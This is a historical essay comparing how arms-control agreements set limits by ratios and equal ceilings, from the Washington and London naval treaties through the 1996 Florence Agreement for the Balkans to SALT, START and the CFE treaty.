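At preliminary talks in London in October 1934, Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a common upper limit on each navy's total tonnage. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Parleys* (1934) reported that the plan gave all countries equal rights regardless of their coastlines or the length of their communications. Japan hoped for a limit low enough to require cuts in its own fleet. It also wanted to abolish or severely restrict what it called aggressive warships, which in practice meant capital ships and carriers.

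Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, described the proposal for a common ceiling as changing 5-5-3 into 3-3-3 or 5-5-5 (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). For capital ships, a ceiling at Japan's existing limit of 315,000 tons would have cut the American and British allowances by 210,000 tons each and left Japan's unchanged. A ceiling of 525,000 tons would have let Japan build another 210,000. The United States preferred an equal percentage cut. According to Papers Past, President Franklin Roosevelt suggested reducing total treaty tonnage by 20 per cent, which would have left the ratio unchanged.

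The United States gave its full answer in January 1936, when Norman Davis argued in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that "Equal armaments do not insure equal security", because a country's defence also depends on its distance from other powers, its bases, its coastline and its overseas responsibilities. In this view, security meant superiority in one's own waters, which the existing ratio already gave every country, and a Japanese fleet equal to the American one would be far larger than Japan needed for defence. Japan had offered small adjustments for countries with greater needs, but the Americans thought these inadequate.

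In its reply, reported in Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*, Britain stressed that a country with duties around the world needs a larger fleet than one that can keep its ships near home. It also warned that if every country had a right to the common limit, small countries could claim fleets as large as their neighbours'.

Japan's ambassador in Washington, Saito Hiroshi, had already objected to the argument about home waters. In remarks from 1934 that Papers Past reprints, he complained that it assumed the American fleet might fight in the western Pacific but never that the Japanese fleet might fight in the eastern Pacific. His objection was a good one, because with equal fleets and equal losses in crossing the ocean, Japan would have the advantage near Japan and the United States near California, and neither could safely attack the other's home coast.

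The American argument holds only if the United States also had to protect interests near Japan, such as the Philippines and its trade with China. Parity would have made these interests much harder to defend, while Japan had no comparable possessions off the American coast. But a fleet strong enough to defend Manila might also be strong enough to threaten Japan. The dispute was partly about whose interests in Asia deserved protection, which a better measure of naval strength could not have settled. Britain had a stronger military case, because it might have to divide its fleet between simultaneous wars in Europe and Asia.

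Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which therefore expired at the end of 1936. The accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for an end to the ratio system and denied any intention of enlarging Japan's navy. Japan attended the main London conference a year later but walked out on 15 January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the total tonnage of any fleet.

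### Germany's 35 per cent

Britain made one more ratio agreement while the Pacific system was failing. The peace treaty of 1919 had restricted Germany to a small navy without submarines, but by 1935 Germany was openly rearming. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a navy with up to 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets. The limit for submarines was 45 per cent, but Germany could claim parity if it thought circumstances required it.

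The German ratio allowed expansion rather than freezing existing strength, since Germany's fleet was far below 35 per cent of Britain's. The ceiling moved with the size of the British fleet, so whenever Britain added 100,000 tons, Germany could add another 35,000. The figure made some military sense for Britain. A German fleet at 35 per cent and a Japanese battle fleet at 60 per cent would together equal 95 per cent of British strength, leaving Britain barely ahead if it had to fight both. That margin would disappear if Italy joined them or Japan exceeded its old ratio.

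Germany claimed submarine parity in December 1938, and Hitler ended the agreement in April 1939. When war began that September, Britain had 15 capital ships. Germany had two modern battleships, the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, three smaller armoured ships, and 57 submarines, about as many submarines as Britain. Germany had not had time to reach 35 per cent in surface ships, so the agreement had probably restrained it little. The agreement had also weakened other limits. When Britain objected that new French battleships would exceed France's Washington allowance, the French replied that Britain had already set aside the naval terms of the 1919 peace.

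### Why Japan left

Japan's complaint about status was genuine. Saito said openly that prestige was at stake. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), the British foreign secretary, John Simon, said that Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, had told him that Japan would never build up to the common limit, and that agreement on the principle of parity would make a tremendous difference in Japan. In a Tokyo report reprinted in Papers Past's *American Opposition*, The Times likewise found nobody suggesting that Japan wanted a fleet as large as America's.

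Britain tried to meet Japan's demand for equality by suggesting a treaty whose preamble would recognise equal sovereign rights while its terms kept existing naval levels, as the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* records. Britain also had in mind fixing each country's building programme by contract. Matsudaira answered that Japan would not accept "shadow without substance" and probably could not accept a binding programme.

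If Japan had no plans to match the other fleets, a contract to stay below them would not have prevented it from building any ships it planned. Japan's refusal suggests that its navy wanted the freedom to build. But the contract would also have restored the inferior ratio under another name, so a government concerned only with status might have refused it too. The negotiations alone are not enough to determine which motive led Japan to refuse.

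The Japanese navy's plans make the military motive more convincing. In the autumn of 1934, while Japan's diplomats were proposing lower limits, the navy began designing the battleships that became the *Yamato* class. They displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, against treaty limits of 35,000 tons and 16 inches. A few much larger ships could partly offset an American lead in numbers. An equal ceiling on total tonnage might have allowed them, but the existing limits on individual ships did not. Matsudaira had told Simon that Japan might need to stay free to choose its types of ships.

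Japan's aims in Asia had also changed since 1922. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan announced that it would leave the League of Nations after the League condemned the occupation. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, wrote that many Japanese officers and nationalists wanted control of trade, and eventually political dominance, across much of East Asia. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador, was urging a naval build-up, so he had reason to stress the danger. He also wrongly predicted that Japan would compromise once the United States showed that it would maintain the ratio. Still, a ratio that kept an American fleet from winning easily near Japan was less useful to a government that expected American opposition to its expansion in China.

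The navy's power at home best explains why Japan left when it did. In 1922 Kato had overruled the officers who opposed 60 per cent. In 1930 the civilian cabinet accepted the London terms over the naval staff's objections, and critics accused the cabinet of violating the emperor's supreme command of the armed forces. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. Naval officers took part in the murder of another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. The navy then forced into retirement several admirals who had supported the treaties.

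Japan accepted similar ratios in 1922 and 1930 because leaders such as Kato were prepared to defend them against naval opposition. By the second London conference, those leaders had died or lost influence, and few people in Tokyo could restrain the navy. *Japan Remaining* (Ashburton Guardian, 1936) repeats a Japanese newspaper's account of the final dispute, in which the Foreign Office wanted to keep negotiating while the navy demanded an early end to the talks.

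Building outside the limits mattered earlier, but it explains the final collapse less well. Competition in cruisers wrecked the Geneva conference and made the 1930 treaty necessary, but that treaty then limited every major class of American, British and Japanese warship. Naval aircraft remained unlimited because, as Harding and Hughes explained in 1921, countries could easily adapt commercial planes for military use. Better aircraft and ships may have made the Pacific a weaker barrier, and American and Japanese delegates argued in 1934 about whether technical progress had changed the security the ratios provided.

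The ships the United States had not built probably mattered more than those the treaties failed to limit. Japan built close to its allowances while the Americans stayed well below theirs for years, so Japan was stronger relative to the United States than the treaty ratio provided. In March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to its full treaty strength. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador to Japan, thought Japan had based its naval policy on the belief that the United States would never build to that level. If Japan stayed in the treaty, it would now lose its lead in modern ships as the Americans built the fleet that the ratio had always allowed them.

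## Ratios based on population and need: from the League of Nations to the Balkans

A ratio based on existing forces favours countries that have already armed. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded to keep the peace, wanted to take needs into account as well. Article 8 of its Covenant called for reducing armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety". The League's Council was to draw up plans for governments to consider, "taking account of the geographical situation and circumstances of each State", and revisit them at least every ten years. The article did not specify which circumstances mattered, or how many extra soldiers a long border justified.

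### Lord Esher's units

In 1922 Lord Esher, a British military reformer who sat on a League commission, proposed a scale for Europe's peacetime armies. Each country would get a whole number of units of 30,000 men. The New Zealand Herald's *Disarming Europe* (1922) printed the list:

| Units | Army | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 180,000 | France |
| 4 | 120,000 | Greece, Italy, Poland |
| 3 | 90,000 | Britain, Czechoslovakia, Netherlands, Romania, Spain, Yugoslavia |
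| 2 | 60,000 | Belgium, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 1 | 30,000 | Portugal |

The peace treaties had already limited Germany to 100,000 men, Hungary to 35,000, Austria to 30,000 and Bulgaria to 20,000. The other countries would have six months to reach their new limits, which would last ten years.

These numbers did not follow population. Norway, with fewer than 3 million people, got twice as many soldiers as Portugal, which had about 6 million. Greece, with about a seventh of Italy's population, got as many as Italy. Greece was at war with Turkey, so it could claim a greater need, but Esher offered no formula linking needs to units. A government that disliked its number could therefore only bargain over it.

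Military experts also objected to counting only peacetime soldiers. Trained reserves, weapons and factories would matter more in a long war, and Germany had more people and heavy industry than France. Lord Robert Cecil, who was drafting a disarmament treaty for the League, argued that no government could make large cuts without a guarantee of help if attacked. He tentatively accepted Esher's scale as an addition to such a guarantee. The British prime minister told Parliament that Esher did not speak for the government (Hansard, 1922). The League dropped the scale and pursued the guarantee, which also failed when Britain and others refused to commit themselves.

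### Germany's demand for equal rights

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks, military aircraft and most heavy artillery, and presented these restrictions as a first step towards limits for everyone. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, Germany demanded "equality of rights", meaning that either the other powers should accept similar restrictions or Germany should be free to rearm. Germany left the talks that summer to press this demand.

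France replied that equal armies would not make the two countries equally safe. Germany had about 65 million people and France about 42 million, so Germany could raise a larger army once a war began. France wanted guarantees of help and international supervision before it made deep cuts. A limit scaled to population would have allowed Germany about 50 percent more soldiers than France, but the French saw Germany's larger population as a reason to allow it fewer.

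In December 1932 Germany returned to the disarmament conference after the main powers accepted its equality "in a system which would provide security for all nations". This wording left open whether equality or security had to come first. In March 1933 the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed letting Germany double its army to 200,000 men, the same number that France, Italy and Poland would each be allowed in Europe. France would be allowed another 200,000 for its overseas territories.

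Hitler was already in power when Britain and France sought a trial period of about four years before the more heavily armed countries gave up weapons. Germany left both the disarmament conference and the League in October 1933, and in April 1934 France refused to approve German rearmament. Many Germans felt aggrieved by their country's unequal treatment, but the demand for equality also helped justify a military build-up. Germany had been evading the Versailles limits since the 1920s, so an earlier concession might not have produced a lasting agreement.

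### The Florence Agreement of 1996

The most thorough use of population to set arms limits followed the Bosnian war of 1992–95. Yugoslavia had broken up, and only Serbia and Montenegro kept the name. Bosnia remained one country but had two parts with separate armies. Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats shared the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, while Serbs ran Republika Srpska.

The peace settlement reached at Dayton, Ohio, included an arms-control annex, OHR's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization* (OHR is the international office that oversees the settlement). It required negotiators to consider population, current holdings, defence needs and relative force levels in the region. If they could not agree on limits within 180 days, a ratio of 5:2:2 would apply to Yugoslavia, Croatia and Bosnia, roughly matching their populations. With Yugoslavia's holdings as the baseline, Yugoslavia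 could keep 75 per cent, while Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30 per cent. The Federation would get two-thirds of Bosnia's allowance and Republika Srpska one-third.

The limits were therefore percentages of Yugoslavia's arsenal, in a ratio based on population. If Yugoslavia had 1,000 tanks, it could keep 750, and Croatia and Bosnia could have 300 each. Bosnia's 300 would be split into 200 for the Federation and 100 for Republika Srpska.

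This fallback largely decided the outcome. In *Arms Control Agreement*, an account from the Croatian side, Bekic (1996) points out that any party that benefited from 5:2:2 could simply stall until the ratio took effect. The agreement that the parties signed in Florence on 14 June 1996 used it for every class of weapon. Anthony and Rotfeld (2001), in *A Future Arms Control Agenda*, give the limits and the number of weapons that the parties destroyed by the end of October 1997:

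| Weapon | Yugoslavia | Croatia | Bosnia | Federation's share | Republika Srpska's share | Destroyed by all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,025 | 410 | 410 | 273 | 137 | 702 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 850 | 340 | 340 | 227 | 113 | 81 |
| Artillery, 75 mm and above | 3,750 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,737 |
| Combat aircraft | 155 | 62 | 62 | 41 | 21 | 60 |
| Attack helicopters | 53 | 21 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

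The ratio was fixed, but negotiators could still bargain over the overall level. Croatia presented its defence needs early, with what Bekic calls the customary "negotiating margin", and won higher limits than the original formula would have given it. Its limits could rise only if Yugoslavia's rose too. Croatia had to scrap about 670 artillery pieces, but it could add 126 tanks to its existing 284 and increase its combat aircraft from 27 to 62.

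The parties set the limits before anyone had verified the baseline holdings. Croatia asked for inspections, but the mediators feared missing the deadline, so the parties settled for corrected declarations. Yugoslavia had a reason to overstate its holdings, because the formula set its limit as a percentage of them. The other parties had a reason to understate theirs, because they would then have fewer weapons to scrap.

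Western intelligence soon found large gaps in the declarations, according to Anthony and Rotfeld. The Federation had reported 2,000 artillery pieces but had about 3,000, and Republika Srpska was accused of having about 2,500, roughly twice its declared number. Republika Srpska later raised the number of weapons it agreed to scrap. It destroyed 2,064 in all, fewer than the 2,200 to 2,300 that Western governments thought full compliance required.

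The agreement still narrowed the military gap. The chief negotiator's report, which Boutros-Ghali (1996) forwarded in *Letter dated 17 June 1996 from the Secretary-General*, put Yugoslavia's limits at about 75 per cent of its holdings. This implies that Yugoslavia started with about 1,370 tanks, nearly five times as many as Croatia had. The limits allowed it 2.5 times as many.

If Yugoslavia and Republika Srpska fought Croatia and the Federation, the Serb side would be allowed 1.7 times as many weapons in every class. That is within the range of 1.2 to 2.1 that Davis calculated as break-even for an attack across a whole theatre. In 1996, the tens of thousands of NATO-led troops in Bosnia probably did more to deter a new war than the ratio did.

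### The agreement today

Bosnia has been a single party to the agreement since 2006, when its two armies were merging, and Montenegro became a separate party after leaving its union with Serbia. The *Joint statement of the States Parties to the Agreement* (2026) from the OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states, reports more than 10,000 weapons destroyed and 843 inspections in 30 years. It describes implementation as continuous, but Yugoslavia suspended its participation during NATO's 1999 bombing campaign and again for several weeks in 2000.

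All four parties remain below their limits, according to ABC Color's *El creciente rearme de los Balcanes erosiona la confianza y estabilidad* (2026). They are nevertheless rearming, partly with weapons the agreement does not cover. Serbia has bought drones and supersonic missiles from China, and Croatia is buying Turkish drones. Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008 and is not a party to the agreement, plans to spend more than €1 billion on its army over four years.

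The parties say they want to modernise the agreement but have not agreed how. Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, notes that the agreement's definition of combat aircraft could include armed drones. Counting them would have little immediate effect, because no party was near its aircraft limit. A separate limit for drones would require a new political bargain.

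Alliances also cause disputes. In 2025 Croatia and Albania, both NATO members, signed a memorandum on defence cooperation with Kosovo. According to European Western Balkans' *Military cooperation between Croatia, Albania and Kosovo prompts harsh reactions in Serbia* (2026), Serbia says the memorandum violates the 1996 agreement. Even if it does not, a ratio among the former Yugoslav states is now a less complete measure of the forces that Serbia might face.

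### Why it lasted

Outside pressure best explains why the parties signed and made the first cuts. The United States, Russia and four European powers supplied the draft texts, and the parties needed an agreement to end the UN arms embargo. OSCE assistants accompanied the inspectors. Outside influence no longer explains the routine cooperation, because the parties kept inspecting one another after they took full responsibility for the agreement in 2015. Some influence remains, since a European force is still in Bosnia.

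No party exceeded the limits, partly because they were all exhausted and short of money. Djokic finds that holdings stayed well below the limits and suggests low military budgets as one possible reason. From 2014 to 2023, neighbouring Romania spent on average three times as much on defence as Serbia and 25 times as much as Bosnia.

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) offers some wider support for this explanation. Only 7 of the 29 European agreements in the study changed the military balance. Lippert's theory is that a stronger party gives up some of its lead only when it struggles to afford that lead, although other conditions also matter. The theory failed to predict three of the seven changes, so a shortage of money is not always necessary.

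By April 1997, 14 countries had pledged at least $376 million to an American-led programme to train and equip the Federation's army. The programme let the Federation replace old weapons within its limits and probably made those limits easier to accept. But Republika Srpska delayed its own cuts partly because the programme alarmed it. NATO observers thought the new equipment had given the Federation the better army, a change that a count of tanks would not show.

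The prospect of joining NATO and the European Union gave governments another reason to cooperate. Konstanty and Schreiber (2006), two officers who worked on the agreement, report that at the tenth-anniversary conference the parties called good regional relations essential to that goal. Croatia joined NATO in 2009 and the EU in 2013, and Montenegro joined NATO in 2017. The two countries continued to inspect each other as allies. This explanation works less well for Serbia, which wants EU membership but does not seek to join NATO.

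The inspectors may also have helped. Some have done the work for more than ten years, and Djokic's interviewees described good relations between inspectors even when their governments were quarrelling. Politicians mostly left them alone, which protected the inspections from nationalist politics but also meant that the trust the inspectors built had little influence on governments.

The naval treaties broke down because parties urgently wanted more weapons than they were allowed, and no party bound by the Balkan ratio has been in that position. The ratio's survival shows that inspections can continue when political relations are bad, but it is much weaker evidence that population is a good basis for military limits.

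### Choosing a yardstick

Negotiators need a yardstick that reflects military need but leaves little room for argument.

| Yardstick | How easy to measure | How a party could manipulate it | How quickly it becomes outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings | Easy for large weapons, with inspections | Build more before the talks or misreport stocks | Within a few years |
| Population | Fairly easy with a reliable census | Dispute who counts as a resident | Usually over decades, but faster in war |
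| Territory | Easy where borders are settled | Include disputed land | Rarely, but sometimes suddenly |
| Border length | Harder than it looks | Choose a more detailed map | The length rarely changes, but the danger across the border can |
| Income | Several reasonable methods | Choose the most favourable method | Within a few years |
| Threats | No common unit | Exaggerate dangers | Whenever governments or alliances change |

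Even border length can be disputed, because a more detailed map shows more bends. Spain and Portugal once published lengths of 987 and 1,214 kilometres for the border they share. Measured national income also depends on how economists compare prices between countries. Russia's economy ranks about tenth in the world at market exchange rates but about fourth when adjusted for local prices.

Population is easier to measure than most alternatives, but the Balkan ratio is out of date. Recent censuses counted about 7.3 million people in Serbia and Montenegro, excluding Kosovo, and 3.9 million in Croatia. If Serbia and Montenegro together kept the old Yugoslav limit of 1,025 tanks, a new population ratio would allow Croatia about 545 instead of 410. Counting Kosovo's 1.6 million people on Serbia's side would lower that figure to about 450. Updating the ratio would therefore require the parties to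 take a position on Kosovo's status.

The threats a country faces best reflect what it needs, but they are the hardest to measure. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, suggested replacing numerical parity with "adequate sufficiency" of defences. Negotiators would still have to decide how much is adequate. A country that fears its neighbour would ask for more weapons, and the neighbour could then cite those weapons as a reason to ask for more too.

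## Equal ceilings reached by unequal cuts: the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe

The Florence negotiators modelled their agreement on a larger 1990 treaty that set equal ceilings on the conventional weapons of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. By then the United States had been demanding numerical equality from the Soviet Union for almost two decades. The demand grew out of a 1972 nuclear agreement in which the United States accepted lower limits than the Soviet Union.

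### SALT I and the case for unequal limits

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set equal limits on missile defences. Each country could defend two areas with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each, as the State Department (1972) explained to President Richard Nixon. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and its limits were unequal. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures:

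| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum on submarines | 710 | 950 |

Either country could add submarine launchers up to its maximum, but only by scrapping the same number of older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a Soviet lead of 38 per cent.

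The Nixon administration replied that the agreement left out the weapons in which the United States led. American missiles were more accurate, and many carried several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs). The agreement did not limit bombers either. The United States still had about 450 B-52s in 1974, according to a paper in Gerald Ford's presidential library, while the Soviet Union had roughly 150 heavy bombers.

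The administration also compared the limits with what the Soviet Union might otherwise have built. The government's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) estimated that within five years the Soviet Union could have had more than 1,000 missiles on 80 to 85 modern submarines. The United States could not launch a new type of missile submarine before 1978. But this argument depended on a forecast, and testimony from 1972, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), pointed out that it did not compare the limits with the forces that existed when the talks began.

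Critics thought the American advantages would not last. According to a summary of their objections in the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs, but the United States could not catch up in launchers. They were right about MIRVs, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in August 1973. A State Department record shows Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defences, arguing that the agreement froze the United States at a 4-to-1 disadvantage in the total load its missiles could carry.

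### The Jackson amendment

Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not give the United States lower limits on intercontinental weapons than the Soviet Union. He did not try to defeat SALT I itself. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972. It was only a request, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators could block any future treaty that did not meet it.

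The amendment did not specify a measure of equality, and Jackson used several. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) collects his statements from the debate. In early August he asked for the same number of land-based and submarine missiles on each side. Later that month he wanted equal numbers of launchers with an allowance for throw-weight, and in September he included bombers. The size of the Soviet lead depended on the measure. It was 38 per cent in missile launchers and about 14 per cent once bombers were included, but 4 to 1 in payload. The vague wording left Jackson free to judge whether a later treaty met the standard.

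### Vladivostok and SALT II

The United States began the next round of talks by proposing equal totals of missiles and bombers. At the time the Soviet Union had about 2,500 and the United States 2,200. A briefing paper in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 9/14/1974* (1974) explains that the proposal made no progress because the Soviet Union would not accept a cut to the American level and the United States had no programme for building up to the Soviet one.

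In October 1974 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered limits of 2,400 launchers for his country and 2,200 for the United States. He justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. According to *SALT II*, an official Department of Defense history, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told President Ford that American plans called for only 1,976 launchers and that 200 more would give the Soviet Union no meaningful strategic advantage. But he advised Ford to insist on equal limits because unequal ones might provoke a political reaction at home.

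In Kissinger's advice, the equal ceiling was mainly a matter of equity and had almost no military purpose. Brezhnev was willing to recognise an American right to 2,400 launchers if the United States agreed not to exercise that right. Japan's ambassador had offered Britain a similar bargain in 1934, saying that Japan wanted the right to an equal fleet but would not build one.

At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for compensation even though, as Firmage and Henry note, the ceiling left out British and French forces and American weapons in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. The weapons that brought the United States closer to parity included about 50 old missiles and 200 old bombers that it wanted to retire but had kept pending an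 agreement.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger thought that counting launchers missed the main danger. Soviet missiles were much larger than American ones, so they could carry more or bigger warheads. He calculated that once they were accurate enough, an attack could destroy 90 per cent of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. Kissinger replied that American submarines and bombers would survive. Because these could still devastate the Soviet Union, his reply was a good one if the aim was to deter an all-out attack, but it was weaker on Schlesinger's worry about a limited war, for which he considered Minuteman the most useful American weapon.

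The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers and would have lowered it to 2,250. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 and the United States 2,283, including many bombers in storage. To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have given up 254 and the United States 33. But the treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, a type the United States did not have and was not allowed to build.

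The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that SALT II was unequal and failed Jackson's test. The vote was 10 to 0, with seven members declining to take a side, according to *The Limits of Arm Control* (Asman, 1983), a paper hostile to the treaty. American negotiators had sought equal totals to satisfy these senators, but the totals did not satisfy them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The Senate never approved it, although both countries said they would observe its limits.

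### START I

In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed cutting long-range nuclear forces by half, but they disagreed about which weapons to count. The Soviet Union wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other country's territory. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986) reports that this rule counted 3,364 American weapons and 2,504 Soviet ones, because American aircraft and missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory while similar Soviet weapons could not reach American territory.

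A 50 per cent cut would then have left about 1,680 American weapons and 1,250 Soviet ones. Although the American total would have been higher, the United States would have had room for only 531 intercontinental missiles and bombers if it kept all 1,149 of its shorter-range systems. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed the Soviet plan, but its arithmetic is correct. Under the American definition, the same percentage cut would have left about 1,110 American missiles and bombers and 1,250 Soviet ones.

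The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in July 1991, used the narrower American definition and set equal ceilings. The holdings below come from the data the two governments exchanged for September 1990.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Equal ceiling | American cut | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 29% | 36% |
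| Warheads, as the treaty counts them | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 | 43% | 42% |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 | 40% | 48% |
| Missile throw-weight (tonnes) | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 | None | 46% |

The throw-weight limit was the same for both countries but required cuts only from the Soviet Union. The treaty also halved the number of heavy Soviet missiles, from 308 to 154. This was close to what Schlesinger had wanted in 1974.

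The counting rules helped the United States too. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry more than a dozen weapons, and the United States had more bombers. The United States made a concession to the Soviet Union by dropping its demand for a ban on mobile land-based missiles, which the Soviet Union had already deployed and which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

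### Why the troop talks in Vienna failed

The troop talks that began in Vienna in 1973 had stalled because the Warsaw Pact proposed a 17 per cent cut, while NATO proposed a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops. The two sides also disagreed over whether the Pact had 805,000 troops or 925,000.

The table shows what each rule would have left, depending on whose count the negotiators used to calculate the cuts and whose count was correct.

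| Rule | Count used for the cuts | Pact withdraws | Pact troops left if the East was right | Pact troops left if the West was right | NATO troops left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 per cent cut | Eastern | 137,000 | 668,000 | 788,000 | 645,000 |
| 17 per cent cut | Western | 157,000 | 648,000 | 768,000 | 645,000 |
| Ceiling of 700,000 | Eastern | 105,000 | 700,000 | 820,000 | 700,000 |
| Ceiling of 700,000 | Western | 225,000 | 580,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |

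The choice of count changed the Pact's withdrawals by only about 20,000 troops under the percentage rule, but by the full 120,000 in dispute under the common ceiling. The West had therefore chosen the rule that depended most on an agreed count. A ceiling based on the Eastern figures would have left the Pact with 120,000 more troops than NATO if those figures were false, while one based on the Western figures would have left it with 120,000 fewer if the Eastern figures were true.

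In 1985 the West offered to postpone the question of troop numbers. The United States would withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, and inspectors would then check the forces that remained. The two sides could not agree on the inspections, and the talks ended in February 1989.

By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for a treaty. In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published figures that put its tanks in Europe at about 59,500 and NATO's at 30,700. The Pact still claimed that NATO led in other weapons, but it no longer denied its own large lead in tanks.

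### The conventional forces treaty of 1990

New negotiations took less than two years. The 22 members of the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It covered land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and set equal ceilings for each alliance on five types of weapon. It limited weapons instead of troops, which are harder to count. The table gives the holdings each alliance declared at signature, rounded to the nearest hundred.

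| Weapon | NATO held | Pact held | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO cut | Pact cut | Most that one country could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 25,100 | 33,200 | 20,000 | 5,100 | 13,200 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,500 | 42,900 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 12,900 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,600 | 27,000 | 20,000 | 600 | 7,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,900 | 8,400 | 6,800 | 0 | 1,600 | 5,150 |
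| Attack helicopters | 1,700 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

The Pact had to give up about 34,700 weapons and NATO about 10,200, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Total holdings fell from 201,005 in November 1990 to 130,813 five years later and 120,384 by January 2000, according to Anthony and Rotfeld. That was well below the limits, because many countries cut more than the treaty required.

These figures understate how much the Soviet Union removed from Europe. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This is one reason the Pact's declared tanks fell from 59,500 to 33,200 in less than two years. The Soviet Union also transferred three army divisions to its coastal defence forces and naval infantry, and argued that their weapons were exempt. After Western protests, it agreed in June 1991 to offset those weapons with cuts elsewhere and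 to destroy another 14,500 weapons beyond the treaty area.

No country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined allowance. This limit applied to everyone but affected only the Soviet Union, which had about 20,700 tanks in the area and would have to scrap or move at least 7,400. The limit's military purpose was to keep the Soviet Union from taking most of the Pact's allowance for itself. Under it, the Soviet army could have no more than two-thirds as many tanks as NATO.

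The treaty also set lower limits on tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery at the northern and southern edges of the area, known as the flanks. Without these limits, Norway and Turkey would have faced weapons that the Soviet Union withdrew from Germany. The limits applied to both alliances, but after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and Ukraine were the only countries with flank limits on part of their own territory.

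Russia could keep only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units on its flanks. The southern flank, once a quiet rear area, included Chechnya, where Russia began a war against separatists in 1994. In 1996 the parties made the flank zone smaller and let Russia keep more weapons in it. Russia exceeded the new limits when it went back to war in Chechnya in 1999. It reported about 3,500 armoured vehicles there, while the revised treaty it signed that November would allow it 2,140 on both flanks.

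### Parity between alliances after one disappeared

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty entered into force, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. Eight of the new states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. The treaty still treated these states and the other former Pact members as a single group with the right to match NATO, although they no longer planned to fight together and some wanted to join NATO.

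Troop numbers, which negotiators in Vienna had discussed for 16 years, also became much less important. In 1992 each government declared its own limit. The limits added up to 5.79 million troops, more than the 5.47 million that the countries had in 1990, so they required no overall cut.

In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, whose tank limits totalled 3,522, joined NATO. If those limits are counted on NATO's side, the treaty's original limits of roughly 20,000 tanks each become about 22,700 for NATO and 16,500 for the other side. That gives NATO a lead of 38 per cent without any new tanks being built.

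The 30 parties signed a revised version, the adapted treaty, in Istanbul in November 1999. It replaced the alliance ceilings with a separate ceiling for each country. It also capped the ground weapons on each country's territory, including those of foreign forces. A country could raise its ceiling only if another country lowered its own, except for some exchanges between its active and stored weapons.

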